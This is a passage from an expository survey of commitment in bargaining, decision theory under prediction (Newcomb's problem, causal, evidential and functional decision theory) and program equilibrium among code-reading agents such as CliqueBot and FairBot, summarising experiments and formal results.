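| Zero or prohibitive, the same for both | Both learn it | Yes |
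| Any size within a range, the same for both | Both, with a tiny error | No |
| Any size within a range, drawn separately and tending to be high | Both, with a tiny error | No |

Making the costs public is therefore not enough to prevent an impasse. The results in the last two rows depend on intermediate costs being possible and on the players seeing them slightly inaccurately. When either player could be the one to concede, these small errors determine which of them does. Suppose both face the same cost, and Ann demands 0.8 and Ben 0.6. Conceding would give Ann 0.4 and Ben 0.2, each minus the cost. Ben has less to gain from conceding, so either Ann concedes or, if the cost is high enough, both stick to their demands. Each player would therefore rather have the smaller demand, and no pair of incompatible demands is stable.

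When costs are either zero or prohibitive, the players can instead settle on a way of conceding that does not depend on their demands, so a larger demand does not make the other side more likely to stand firm. Ellingsen and Miettinen build this into their model by fixing the chance of success in advance, which is why their players ask for everything.

### Commitments that wear off and deals that set precedents

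In the models so far, a failed negotiation ends the game. In *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014), the parties can bargain indefinitely, and their commitments last until they decay at random. The parties start with incompatible commitments and agree once one of these decays. This creates a war of attrition in which patient or less risk-averse negotiators can expect a larger share.

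The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms of the deal. When Ben's commitment lapses, he can accept Ann's terms or bind himself again and wait for hers to lapse, so she has to offer him as much as waiting is worth to him. Suppose they discount the future at 5 percent a year and each commitment lapses at a rate of 10 percent a year. The dispute then lasts five years on average, and Ben gets 0.4 of the pie. If commitments lapse at 50 percent a year, the dispute lasts one year on average and Ben gets about 0.48. At 1 percent, he gets 0.14.

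In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) lets players make new demands after every impasse, and the cost of conceding rises with the amount conceded. Players agree immediately if they would renegotiate any plan that involved a pointless delay. Without that condition, there are also equilibria in which they start with extreme demands and soften them over time.

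Pei considers two players, Ann and Ben, who divide a new pie in every period. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division they carried out, so an unfair deal sets a precedent. If their claims clash, they lose the current pie but the precedent doesn't change. Therefore, if the last division was equal, Ben can commit to half to stop Ann from setting a precedent in her favour, even if she claims everything.

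This can give both players a reason to commit to half. Sometimes they stay flexible to save the cost of committing, and sometimes they claim everything in case the other is flexible. Pei proves that in some equilibria, as the players become more patient and the cost of commitment falls, they commit to half in almost every period. In a single negotiation, nobody pays to commit to half. If the default division does not depend on past deals, the players again commit only to taking everything. Pei does not show that players would reach the fair equilibrium, and in other equilibria they often clash.

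### Groups that need everyone's consent

In January 2019 the European Commission complained that the unanimity rule had blocked key proposals on growth, competitiveness and tax for years. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (2023), which appeared in 2025 as *Commitment and conflict in unanimity bargaining*, Miettinen and Vanberg study how commitments could cause such delays. In each round, every member can try to commit to rejecting any offer below some threshold, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability. A randomly chosen member's own commitment then lapses, and that member proposes a division. If the vote on it fails, a new round begins.

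With three members and a unanimity rule, there is always an equilibrium in which each member demands so much that they can reach a deal only if at least one of the two responders' commitments fails. Suppose each commitment holds with probability 0.9 and a payoff loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay. The members then have a 19 percent chance of a deal in each round, and delay destroys about 30 percent of the pie's value on average. If exactly one responder's commitment holds when they agree, that responder gets 0.58 of the pie and the other two members get 0.21 each.

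An equilibrium with more moderate demands and no delay also exists if commitments hold at least half the time. When they hold less often, a member gains by demanding more and hoping that the other responder's commitment fails, much as Ann did when she asked for 0.6.

Larger groups can agree much less often. In the most aggressive equilibrium, the group agrees only if at most one responder's commitment holds. If each commitment holds half the time, a group of three agrees in 75 percent of rounds, but a group of ten agrees in only 2 percent.

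If a deal needs less than unanimous consent, the delay disappears in every equilibrium Miettinen and Vanberg consider. A proposer can leave out whoever demands the most, so members undercut each other until nobody demands more than they expect to get by waiting. Two bargainers cannot avoid the delay this way, since neither can make a deal without the other.

### Committing to payments instead of demands

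People can also commit to paying each other. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) compares different orders of commitment in games where one person advises another. For example, a shopkeeper knows whether a product is sound, and a customer decides whether to buy it. The shopkeeper can promise a refund if the product is defective, and the customer can promise a reward for good advice. The table shows how the order affects their combined payoff.

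| Who commits first | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Both at once | Can be worse than every equilibrium without promises | May fall short of the highest possible total |
| The adviser | At least as good as the best decision made without advice | May fall short of the highest possible total |
| The person who decides | Can be worse than without promises | Always reaches the highest possible total |

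Simultaneous promises can do harm even when each is strictly the best response to the other. Taking turns helps, but neither order guarantees both that there are no bad equilibria and that a fully efficient one exists.

### What people do in the laboratory

Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, tested commitments that cost nothing and never fail. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena each divided €12 with a new partner. The proposer offered a division, and the responder set the lowest share they would accept. Without a deal, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In some sessions nobody could commit beforehand, in others only the responder could, and in the rest both could commit simultaneously.

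A self-interested responder who can commit should claim €10, leaving the proposer no better off than without a deal. The proposer gains nothing by committing, since waiting and matching the responder's claim is better. In practice, no responder claimed €10. Responders committed to about €6.40 on average, and when both sides could commit, almost everyone on both sides ended up claiming €5 or €6.

Once the students had gained experience, these simultaneous commitments were rarely incompatible. By the end, pairs in which both students could commit were about 26 percentage points more likely to agree than pairs in which neither could. Chlaß and Miettinen think the students may have been returning restraint with restraint, or cared about having equal opportunities. An equal split was also an obvious way to make compatible demands. The experiment does not test the gamble in Ellingsen and Miettinen's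 2008 model, because no commitment could fail and leave an opening for the other side.

Chlaß and Miettinen also describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which responders chose both a minimum share and a penalty for accepting less. Many set the penalty too low to bind themselves, although proposers conceded more to those who set it high enough. In some sessions responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own, so they could tell which demands would lead to an impasse, but this did not change what they did.

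## Decision theory when the other side predicts you, 1969 to 2017

Schelling's commitments work only if the other side learns of them in time. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick published a problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb, in which the other side has already predicted what the agent will do and so does not need to learn of a commitment.

In *Newcomb's problem*, Ann faces two boxes. She can see $1,000 in the first. The second is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box.

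| Newcomb's problem | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Ann takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Ann takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column Ann gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But people who take both almost always find the opaque box empty, while people who take only the opaque box almost always get $1 million.

### News and effects

A different theory supports each answer. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome, and *causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished the two in 1978, developing an idea from a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker.

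Let *S* stand for a state of the world that Ann cannot influence, such as the prediction, and let *u*(*A*, *S*) be her payoff if she does *A* in that state. The value of *A* is then

- the sum over *S* of *P*(*S* | *A*) × *u*(*A*, *S*) in EDT, and
- the sum over *S* of *P*(*S*) × *u*(*A*, *S*) in CDT.

EDT differs from CDT only in using the probability of each state given that Ann does *A*. Given that she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one box is worth $990,000. Given that she takes both, it is there with probability 0.01, so both are worth $11,000. In CDT, the million is there with some probability *p* whatever she does, so one box is worth *p* million dollars and both are worth $1,000 more.

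The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone who left the $1,000 behind would still have done better by taking it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can concede that a rational person who expects to face the problem should cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will respond to it, even though taking one box remains irrational. Gauthier's critics said much the same about his constrained maximiser, who also gains from having a disposition and loses by acting on it.

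In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reject the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They argue that a predictor would be unfair if it rewarded people for using a particular theory, but this one responds only to what the player will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason.

EDT also has trouble with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who follows EDT will refuse to smoke because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, although refusing does nothing to prevent cancer. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) sets out Ellery Eells's defence of EDT, known as the *tickle defence*. The lesion can influence the choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. Once she knows those, her choice gives her no further evidence about the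 lesion, so she can smoke. The same argument leads her to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a case that the tickle defence does not cover. Ann has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor sends her a letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house has no termites, so under EDT she should pay, however well she knows her own inclinations. Under CDT she should keep her money, since paying has no effect on termites.

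### The other prisoner as predictor

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that Nozick's puzzle, which may seem too far-fetched to matter, already arises in a common kind of conflict. Two prisoners, Ann and Ben, may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves the $1,000. In Newcomb's problem, Ann receives the million if and only if the predictor expects her to leave the $1,000. If Ben thinks much as she does, his choice is a kind of prediction of hers.

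Lewis points out that the predictor could make the prediction before, during or after Ann's choice, as long as she cannot affect it. This is the game theorist's idea of simultaneous moves applied to predictions. The prediction does not have to be very accurate either. With these sums, EDT and CDT disagree as soon as Ann thinks it is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. In general, the threshold is (1 + *k*)/2, where *k* is the sure gain divided by the prize that depends on the prediction.

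The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far has the same form. Defecting adds 1 to Ann's payoff whatever Ben does, and his cooperation adds 3, so *k* is one third and the threshold is two thirds. To check this, let *r* be the probability that Ben's choice matches hers. EDT then values

- cooperating at 3*r* + 0(1 − *r*) = 3*r*, and
- defecting at 1*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 3*r*.

Cooperating is better when *r* is above two thirds. A CDT agent instead assigns a fixed probability *p* to Ben cooperating, so cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1. She therefore defects no matter how alike she and Ben are. Lewis would have defected even if he were certain that the other prisoner would choose as he did.

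The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that a prisoner who is sure both will choose alike no longer considers the two unequal outcomes possible, and so no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma. The objection is weaker at the low thresholds Lewis had in mind, where the prisoner still thinks unequal outcomes quite likely.

If Ben chooses first and Ann sees his choice, her own choice no longer gives her evidence about his, because she already knows it. This holds even if she is still certain that they think alike. Defecting gives her more whatever he did, so both theories now tell her to defect, and if Ben foresees this, he defects too. With *r* at 0.9, two EDT agents expect 2.7 each when neither sees the other's choice, but they get only 1 each when one of them does. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent will sometimes pay for a blindfold.

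People also cooperate more in Prisoner's Dilemmas when they don't know the other player's choice. Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) by having the same participants play under three conditions, sometimes learning the other player's choice before making their own and sometimes not.

| What the participant knew | Share who cooperated |
|---|---|
| The other player had defected | 3% |
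| The other player had cooperated | 16% |
| Nothing | 37% |

It seems that anyone who would defect after hearing either piece of news should also defect without hearing it. Leonard Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*, and it implies that the last figure should lie between the other two.

The figures are consistent with people following EDT and thinking that others will choose as they do. Shafir and Tversky instead proposed that people who face uncertainty often fail to work through what they would do in each case, and they applied the same explanation to Newcomb's problem. The three rates do not show which explanation is right. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, asked players what they expected the other player to do, rather than telling them, and found the effect again. It also appeared in a game that was not a dilemma, which suggests that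 it does not depend on the temptation to defect.

### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper found a case where a CDT agent does not know what to do, unlike in Newcomb's problem, where taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction was. Ann meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death predicts perfectly where she will be and goes there. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, survival adds 1,000,000 to Ann's payoff and the journey subtracts 1,000.

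| Death in Damascus | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stays | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Ann flees | 999,000 | −1,000 |

This resembles Matching Pennies against an opponent who always wins. The choice is easy under EDT because Ann will die in either city, so she should stay and save the 1,000.

A CDT agent's answer depends on what she expects to do. Suppose Ann is 80 percent sure that she will stay. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Death will be in Damascus. Treating that chance as fixed, she values staying at 200,000 and fleeing at 799,000, so she leans towards fleeing. But the more she leans that way, the more likely she thinks it is that Death will be in Aleppo, and the better staying looks. If she insists on settling her beliefs before she acts, she may run out of time to decide.

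Brian Skyrms described how such deliberation could end. In his model, which Khan explains, the probability an agent gives an act rises or falls in proportion to that act's current advantage. Ann stops when neither act has an advantage, which happens when she gives staying a probability of 50.05 percent and fleeing 49.95 percent. James Joyce recommends this state, and if Ann has a chance device with those odds, she can let it choose.

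Yudkowsky and Soares think this answer exposes a flaw in CDT. At the balance point, Ann values staying and fleeing at 499,500 each, although she knows she will die. Suppose someone offers to sell her a coin for a dollar, and even Death cannot predict how it will land. If she stays on heads and flees on tails, she survives half the time, which is worth 499,500 before subtracting the dollar. She already values each act that highly without the coin, so she refuses to pay and gives up an even chance of survival.

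The balance may also be unstable. Schwarz, in *Decision problems without equilibria*, supposes that Death can foresee which act Ann's indecision will eventually lead to. Staying undecided then means certain death. But while she is undecided, Ann thinks Death could be in either city, so either definite choice seems to offer an even chance of survival. She would therefore prefer to choose, but as soon as she leans towards one city, the other looks better again. Schwarz is unsure what she should do. A reader of his post replied that Ann cannot choose indecision, so she need not compare it with the two acts, and in that case an equilibrium exists. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not an option, but maintained that a theory that leaves people undecided must take into account how indecision harms them.

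### Equilibria for people who treat their choices as evidence

Nash equilibrium assumes causal reasoning, since each player considers changing their own action while the other's stays the same. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a counterpart, the *dependency equilibrium*, for players who treat their own choices as evidence about the other's.

It consists of a probability for every pair of actions. From these, each player can work out how likely the other's actions are given each of their own. The probabilities are in equilibrium if every action that a player might take has the highest expected payoff by this calculation. To calculate the payoff of an action with probability zero, one gives every pair of actions at least some small probability, does the calculation, and lets the small probabilities shrink to zero.

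In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that Ann and Ben almost certainly both cooperate, and that if they don't, they almost certainly both defect. If Ann cooperates, Ben has very probably cooperated too, so her expected payoff is about 3. If she defects, he has very probably defected too, so her expected payoff is about 1. The same is true for Ben, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

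Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium. Players may regard their choices as unrelated, so every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. In Chicken, mutual swerving qualifies because each driver may believe that going straight would mean the other was going straight too. The crash does not qualify, because a driver who swerves gets at least 1 whatever the other does. In Trip, both players going and both players waiting qualify. Two players could support these same outcomes with conditional strategies, including the stalemate in Trip.

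### Choosing the policy instead of the act

Both CDT and EDT do badly in *Parfit's hitchhiker*. Ann is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay him $1,000 when they arrive. He cannot make her pay, but he can predict with 99 percent accuracy whether she will. Her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. Once she is in the city, paying would not cause anything good or be evidence of anything good, so an agent who follows either theory would keep the money. The driver will probably predict this and leave her behind.

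Ann would do better if she evaluated the whole plan before learning whether he would take her. If she would pay, he takes her 99 percent of the time and she ends up with $999,000. If she would refuse, he takes her only when he makes a mistake.

| Ann's policy | Left in the desert | Taken to the city | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on arrival | 1% | 99% | 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 |
| Refuse on arrival | 99% | 1% | 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 |

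Paying remains the better policy as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03 percent of the time.

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) makes this kind of calculation its general rule. Wei Dai set it out in 2009, and Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* names Vladimir Nesov as its co-inventor. A *policy* says what to do after each possible observation, like a strategy in game theory. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

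sum over outcomes *o* of *P*(*o* if π) × *U*(*o*),

where *U* measures how good an outcome is, and *P* gives the probabilities that the agent had before observing anything. She then does whatever that policy prescribes for what she observes. In the formula, "*o* if π" can mean either that the policy would bring about the outcome or that it would be evidence for it, so UDT has both a causal and an evidential version.

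UDT also holds that an agent decides the output of its algorithm, wherever that algorithm runs. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, attribute this view to Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reached it independently. For example, two identical programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cannot choose differently, so a program that considers what would happen if it cooperated should imagine both of them cooperating.

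*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares present in their 2017 paper, develops this view. They compare Ann and her predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one of them correctly showing a different sum while the other still shows 7336. After observing *x*, an FDT agent chooses the *a* that maximises

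*E*(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

Here *V* is her payoff, *P* her beliefs, and *G* a diagram of what depends on what. The instruction "do" sets the output of her decision procedure to *a* and changes everything that depends on it, including good predictions of it. A CDT agent makes the same kind of calculation but changes only her physical act and its effects.

FDT therefore recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperating with an exact copy and staying in Damascus. It also recommends smoking in the lesion case, because the lesion, unlike a prediction, does not depend on the agent's reasoning. When she sees something new, she asks what the procedure should output for that observation, without discarding the cases that the observation rules out. The paper's formula selects one action at a time, but Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, which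 they say matters in some problems with several agents.

### Seeing the other's move without giving in to it

Someone who has chosen a policy uses an observation to determine which part of the policy to carry out, not to reconsider which policy is best. This matters most for a second mover whom the first mover can predict.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma where Ann moves first and Ben sees her move, Ann predicts how Ben will respond and does what is best for her. If Ben decides only after seeing her move, both defect, as before. If he instead chooses among the four policies of Howard's first metagame, matching her move gets her to cooperate and gives him 3, while always defecting gives him 1 and the other two policies give him 0. He therefore chooses to match, and cooperates when he sees her cooperate, although defecting would then give him 4.

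Schelling's second mover needed some device to make this same promise binding. In a related proposal in 1975, the political scientist Steven Brams applied Newcomb's assumption of predictability to both prisoners, with one as leader and the other as follower, and reached a solution that agreed with Howard's. A policy-chooser does not cooperate out of kindness. If Ann were going to cooperate without predicting Ben, his best policy would be to defect.

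As with the hitchhiker, Ben's better policy depends on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose Ann is right about his policy with probability *a* and otherwise mistakes a matcher for a defector or vice versa. Matching gives Ben 3*a* + (1 − *a*) on average, and always defecting gives him *a* + 4(1 − *a*), so matching is better when Ann is right more than 60 percent of the time.

In the *ultimatum game*, Ann proposes how to divide €10, and if Ben refuses, neither gets anything. Once she has offered him €1, he should accept under both CDT and EDT, since €1 is better than nothing. If she predicts this, she will offer €1. According to Arbital, updateless agents refuse such offers. If Ann deals in whole euros, would settle for keeping €1, and predicts Ben perfectly, his best policy is to refuse anything below €9. She then offers €9, and he never has to refuse.

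Chicken works the same way. Ann moves first, and Ben sees whether she has gone straight. If she expects him to swerve when she goes straight, she goes straight and he gets 1. If his policy is to go straight whatever she does and she predicts it, she swerves and he gets 4. He gains the first mover's advantage while moving second, without throwing away his steering wheel. The required accuracy in the table again assumes that when Ann is wrong, she mistakes one policy for the other.

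| Game | Ben's payoff if he responds to what he sees | His best policy | Payoff if she predicts it | Accuracy she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | Match her | 3 | 60% |
| Ultimatum game | 1 | Refuse less than €9 | 9 | 53% |
| Chicken | 1 | Always go straight | 4 | 57% |

The worse the crash, the more accurately Ann must predict Ben for the stubborn policy to benefit him. If each driver lost 5 in a crash, Ben should adopt the policy only if Ann is right more than 75 percent of the time. These gains also depend on Ann adapting to what she predicts. If she sticks to her own policy instead, the two may collide, a problem that later writers took up.

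Yudkowsky and Soares use blackmail to show what such a policy can cost. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing both him and Ann $1,000,000, unless she pays him $1,000. He starts it only if he predicts that she will pay. If she would pay, she loses $1,000 every time. If she would refuse and he wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009, she loses $900 on average, so she should refuse, even on the rare occasion when the program is already running and refusing costs her $1,000,000. If the probability of this mistake were above 0.001, she should pay.

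### Is it rational to follow the plan?

Many philosophers object to that last step, because by the time the hitchhiker reaches the city, the driver has already done everything she needed, and paying only makes her poorer. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou describes the general puzzle that committing to something seems redundant if one would prefer it anyway and irrational if one would not.

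Will MacAskill sharpens the objection with an example called Bomb. Ann must take one of two boxes. She can see a live bomb in the left one, and taking the right one costs her a little. A predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right box. If she were someone who takes the left box, he would almost certainly have put no bomb in it, and she would have avoided the small cost. Under FDT, she should therefore take the left box even though she can see the bomb and will die. Critics think this refutes the theory.

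Defenders answer that the policy must be judged over all the cases it applies to. Taking the left box kills Ann in one case in a trillion trillion and leaves her better off in all the others. A person who thinks this risk is too great for the gain can choose the other policy, but must make that judgment beforehand, not only once the bomb is visible.

Andreou surveys more general defences of *resoluteness*, the willingness to keep to a plan against one's present preferences. Some philosophers argue that it is rational not to reconsider a plan. Others argue that one should judge ways of deliberating by their results, and that an act is rational if it comes from a good one. If they are right, people need locked steering wheels and enforceable bets only to make up for a lack of resolve.

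Yudkowsky and Soares add that a correct theory should recommend its own use. An agent who follows CDT and expects to meet predictors would, if she could, change herself to stop following it in future problems. Joyce and some other causal theorists accept this and hold that such inconsistency over time can be rational. Both sides agree about which dispositions win more, so comparing winnings cannot settle their dispute. They disagree about whether an act is rational because it belongs to a good policy or because it is best at the time of acting.

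### What would happen if the algorithm did something else?

A second objection is that UDT and FDT depend on answering questions that nobody knows how to answer precisely. A deterministic program can give only one output in a given situation, so asking what would happen if it gave another is like asking what would follow if 6288 and 1048 had a different sum.

Soares and Fallenstein try to answer this with formal proofs. Their version of UDT starts with the best outcome and works down. For each outcome, it searches for a proof that the program choosing some action implies that outcome, and it takes the first action for which it finds one. Suppose two copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 for exploiting the other, 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. No action provably leads to 3, because the copies must choose the same action. The search then finds a proof that cooperating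 leads to 2, so each copy cooperates.

The method can go wrong when it evaluates a different program. Suppose that program always chooses Low, which yields 1, although Medium would yield 2 and High 3. The program provably never chooses Medium, so the statement "if it chooses Medium, the outcome is 3" is true in ordinary logic, where any if-then statement with a false condition is true. The search may therefore recommend Medium. Soares and Fallenstein report that this does not happen when the method evaluates itself. The method also has trouble with chance and with other agents that search for proofs about it.

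FDT avoids proofs by taking the diagram of dependencies as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say that constructing such a diagram from observation is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They consider the difficulty technical, since mathematicians reason about conjectures that may be false, and people can often tell when someone is predicting them. These examples show that rough methods exist, but two agents using different ones may disagree about whether their choices are linked.

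### Agents that are nearly the same

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that real agents following functional decision theory (FDT) would defect, because they can only approximate the theory and will do so in different ways. Suppose Ann and Ben are two such agents. When Ann imagines her algorithm giving a different output, Ben's output doesn't change, because he runs a different algorithm. She therefore defects, as an agent following causal decision theory (CDT) would.

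Ann could allow for some chance *s* that they run exactly the same algorithm. With the payoffs used here, cooperating gains her 2 if they do and loses her 1 if they don't, so she should cooperate when *s* is above one third. But the post argues that approximations can differ in so many ways that the chance of an exact match is far too small.

Its remedy is the evidential version of UDT. Two approximations of the same theory will tend to agree even if neither depends on the other, so Ann's choice is still evidence about Ben's. If they match more than two thirds of the time, she cooperates. This brings back the correlation threshold of ordinary EDT, but she now applies it to policies, so she can still cooperate even if she sees Ben's move first. The evidential version also has problem cases, including Troll Bridge, a logical analogue of the smoking lesion.

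The post considers ways to rescue the causal version. Two agents might follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems and approximate it only in hard ones. But they would have to draw the line between simple and hard in exactly the same place, which is unlikely if one has more computing power. Each might instead treat the other's approximation as partly dependent on the ideal theory, and act as if it could influence that theory's output. It is unclear whether this influence exists or the agents would only be pretending that it does. The evidential version is also at risk if the agents develop from different principles and do not approximate a common ideal, because their choices may then match too rarely for either to cooperate.

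## Programs that read each other's code, 1984 to today

Suppose Ann and Ben each write a computer program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's source code before it cooperates or defects. Neither player can change their program after submitting it, so each has committed to a policy that the other's program can read instead of guessing.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that if both players use the obvious program, which runs the other player's program and copies what it does, neither program ever finishes. Ann's program begins by running Ben's, which begins by running Ann's again, and so on. This is a waiting deadlock much like the one over the trip, since each program needs the other's output before it can produce its own.

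Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each run by an AI system whose code is public. Each fund has $10,000 left to give. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2, but each values a dollar spent cleaning up its own town at 3. The funds therefore face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating means giving to fight global warming.

In a *program game*, the players choose programs instead of actions. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, just as mutual defection is in the original game. Since 1984, researchers have found three main kinds of program that cooperate in equilibrium and avoid the regress.

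### Cooperating only with a copy

A program can avoid the regress by comparing the other program's code with its own, without running either. It cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984, J. V. Howard (not the Nigel Howard of the metagames) in 1988, and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

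If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 3. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program defects and she gets at most 1. The same holds for Ben, so neither gains by changing. Ben's program reads Ann's after she submits it, so her choice of program causally affects what his does. She therefore doesn't need evidential decision theory to see that changing would not help her.

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games by extending this idea. The players agree on what each program should do, and each program punishes the other player if the other code is not what they agreed. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state the result as follows. A set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when

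- the players could produce those payoffs by each choosing an action independently, at random if they like, and
- each player gets at least their *minimax payoff*, which is the most they can still get when the others do whatever hurts them most.

In Trip, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, this equals the maxmin payoff from the folk theorem for conditional strategies. Programs can therefore support the same outcomes as conditional strategies, including the stalemate in Trip.

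In 2010 Adam Kalai and three co-authors proved a similar theorem for commitment devices in general. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) explain in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that Kalai's group was mainly thinking of human institutions, such as legal contracts and firms competing on price. The devices in the Kalai group's model are deterministic, whereas Tennenholtz's programs can make random choices while they run. However, the model's players may pick a device at random and decide whether to let others see it.

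Exact matching breaks easily. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld notes that if one player types an extra space, the two programs defect against each other. The same happens if one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but this is harder for people who write long programs separately.

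Looser comparisons of text can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained such words and defected anyway. A program could instead carry a list of acceptable opponents, but Barasz and colleagues object that the program's author then has to do all the reasoning in advance.

### Cooperating on proof

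Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out whether another program would cooperate with it. Their *FairBot* searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can describe programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

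Two FairBots always cooperate with each other, although it seems that they could also both defect, as two players who match each other could. Vladimir Slepnev first proved that they cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

*Löb's theorem* concerns statements of the form "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". The axioms prove such a statement only when they also prove *P* itself, so they don't prove it for every *P*. The argument goes roughly like this.

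1. Logicians can construct a sentence *L* that is equivalent to "if *L* is provable, then *P*".
2. Suppose *L* has a proof. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, so the axioms also prove that *L* is provable. Combining this with *L* gives a proof of *P*.
3. The axioms are strong enough to carry out step 2 themselves, so they prove "if *L* is provable, then *P* is provable".
4. By assumption, they also prove "if *P* is provable, then *P*". Together these give "if *L* is provable, then *P*", which is equivalent to *L*. So *L* has a proof.
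5. By the reasoning in step 2, *P* has a proof too.

To apply this to two FairBots, let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* is provable, then each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and *P* is true. The axioms prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem they also prove *P*. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is searching for and cooperates.

Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. Since FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate, no program can get 4 against it, and 3 is the next best payoff. The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. They can even use somewhat different axioms.

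Two FairBots cooperate with each other because each tries to prove that the other will cooperate. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes a reversed version, RaifBot, which defects if it can prove that the other program will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with defection in place of cooperation, shows that two RaifBots defect against each other, even though RaifBot looks more generous than FairBot because it cooperates when it can't prove what the other program will do.

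The post also describes ContrarianBot, which tries to do the opposite of the other program. It defects if it can prove that the other program cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. If it met a copy of itself and proved that the copy would cooperate, the copy would find the same proof and defect, so the axioms would imply something false. No such proof exists, so both programs cooperate, although neither can prove that the other will.

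Proof search also settles the case of one player who matches and another who reverses, for which reaction functions gave no outcome. When ContrarianBot meets FairBot, it can't prove that FairBot cooperates. If it could, ContrarianBot would defect, and FairBot would have proved something false, since it cooperates only after proving that ContrarianBot does. ContrarianBot therefore cooperates. FairBot can't prove this, because a proof that ContrarianBot's search finds nothing would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. FairBot therefore defects and gets 4.

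FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, though it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a serious flaw. They compare it to someone with a cold who goes out and infects friends to repay the virus for not having mutated into something worse. The virus does not respond to the person's decisions, so the person has no reason to repay it.

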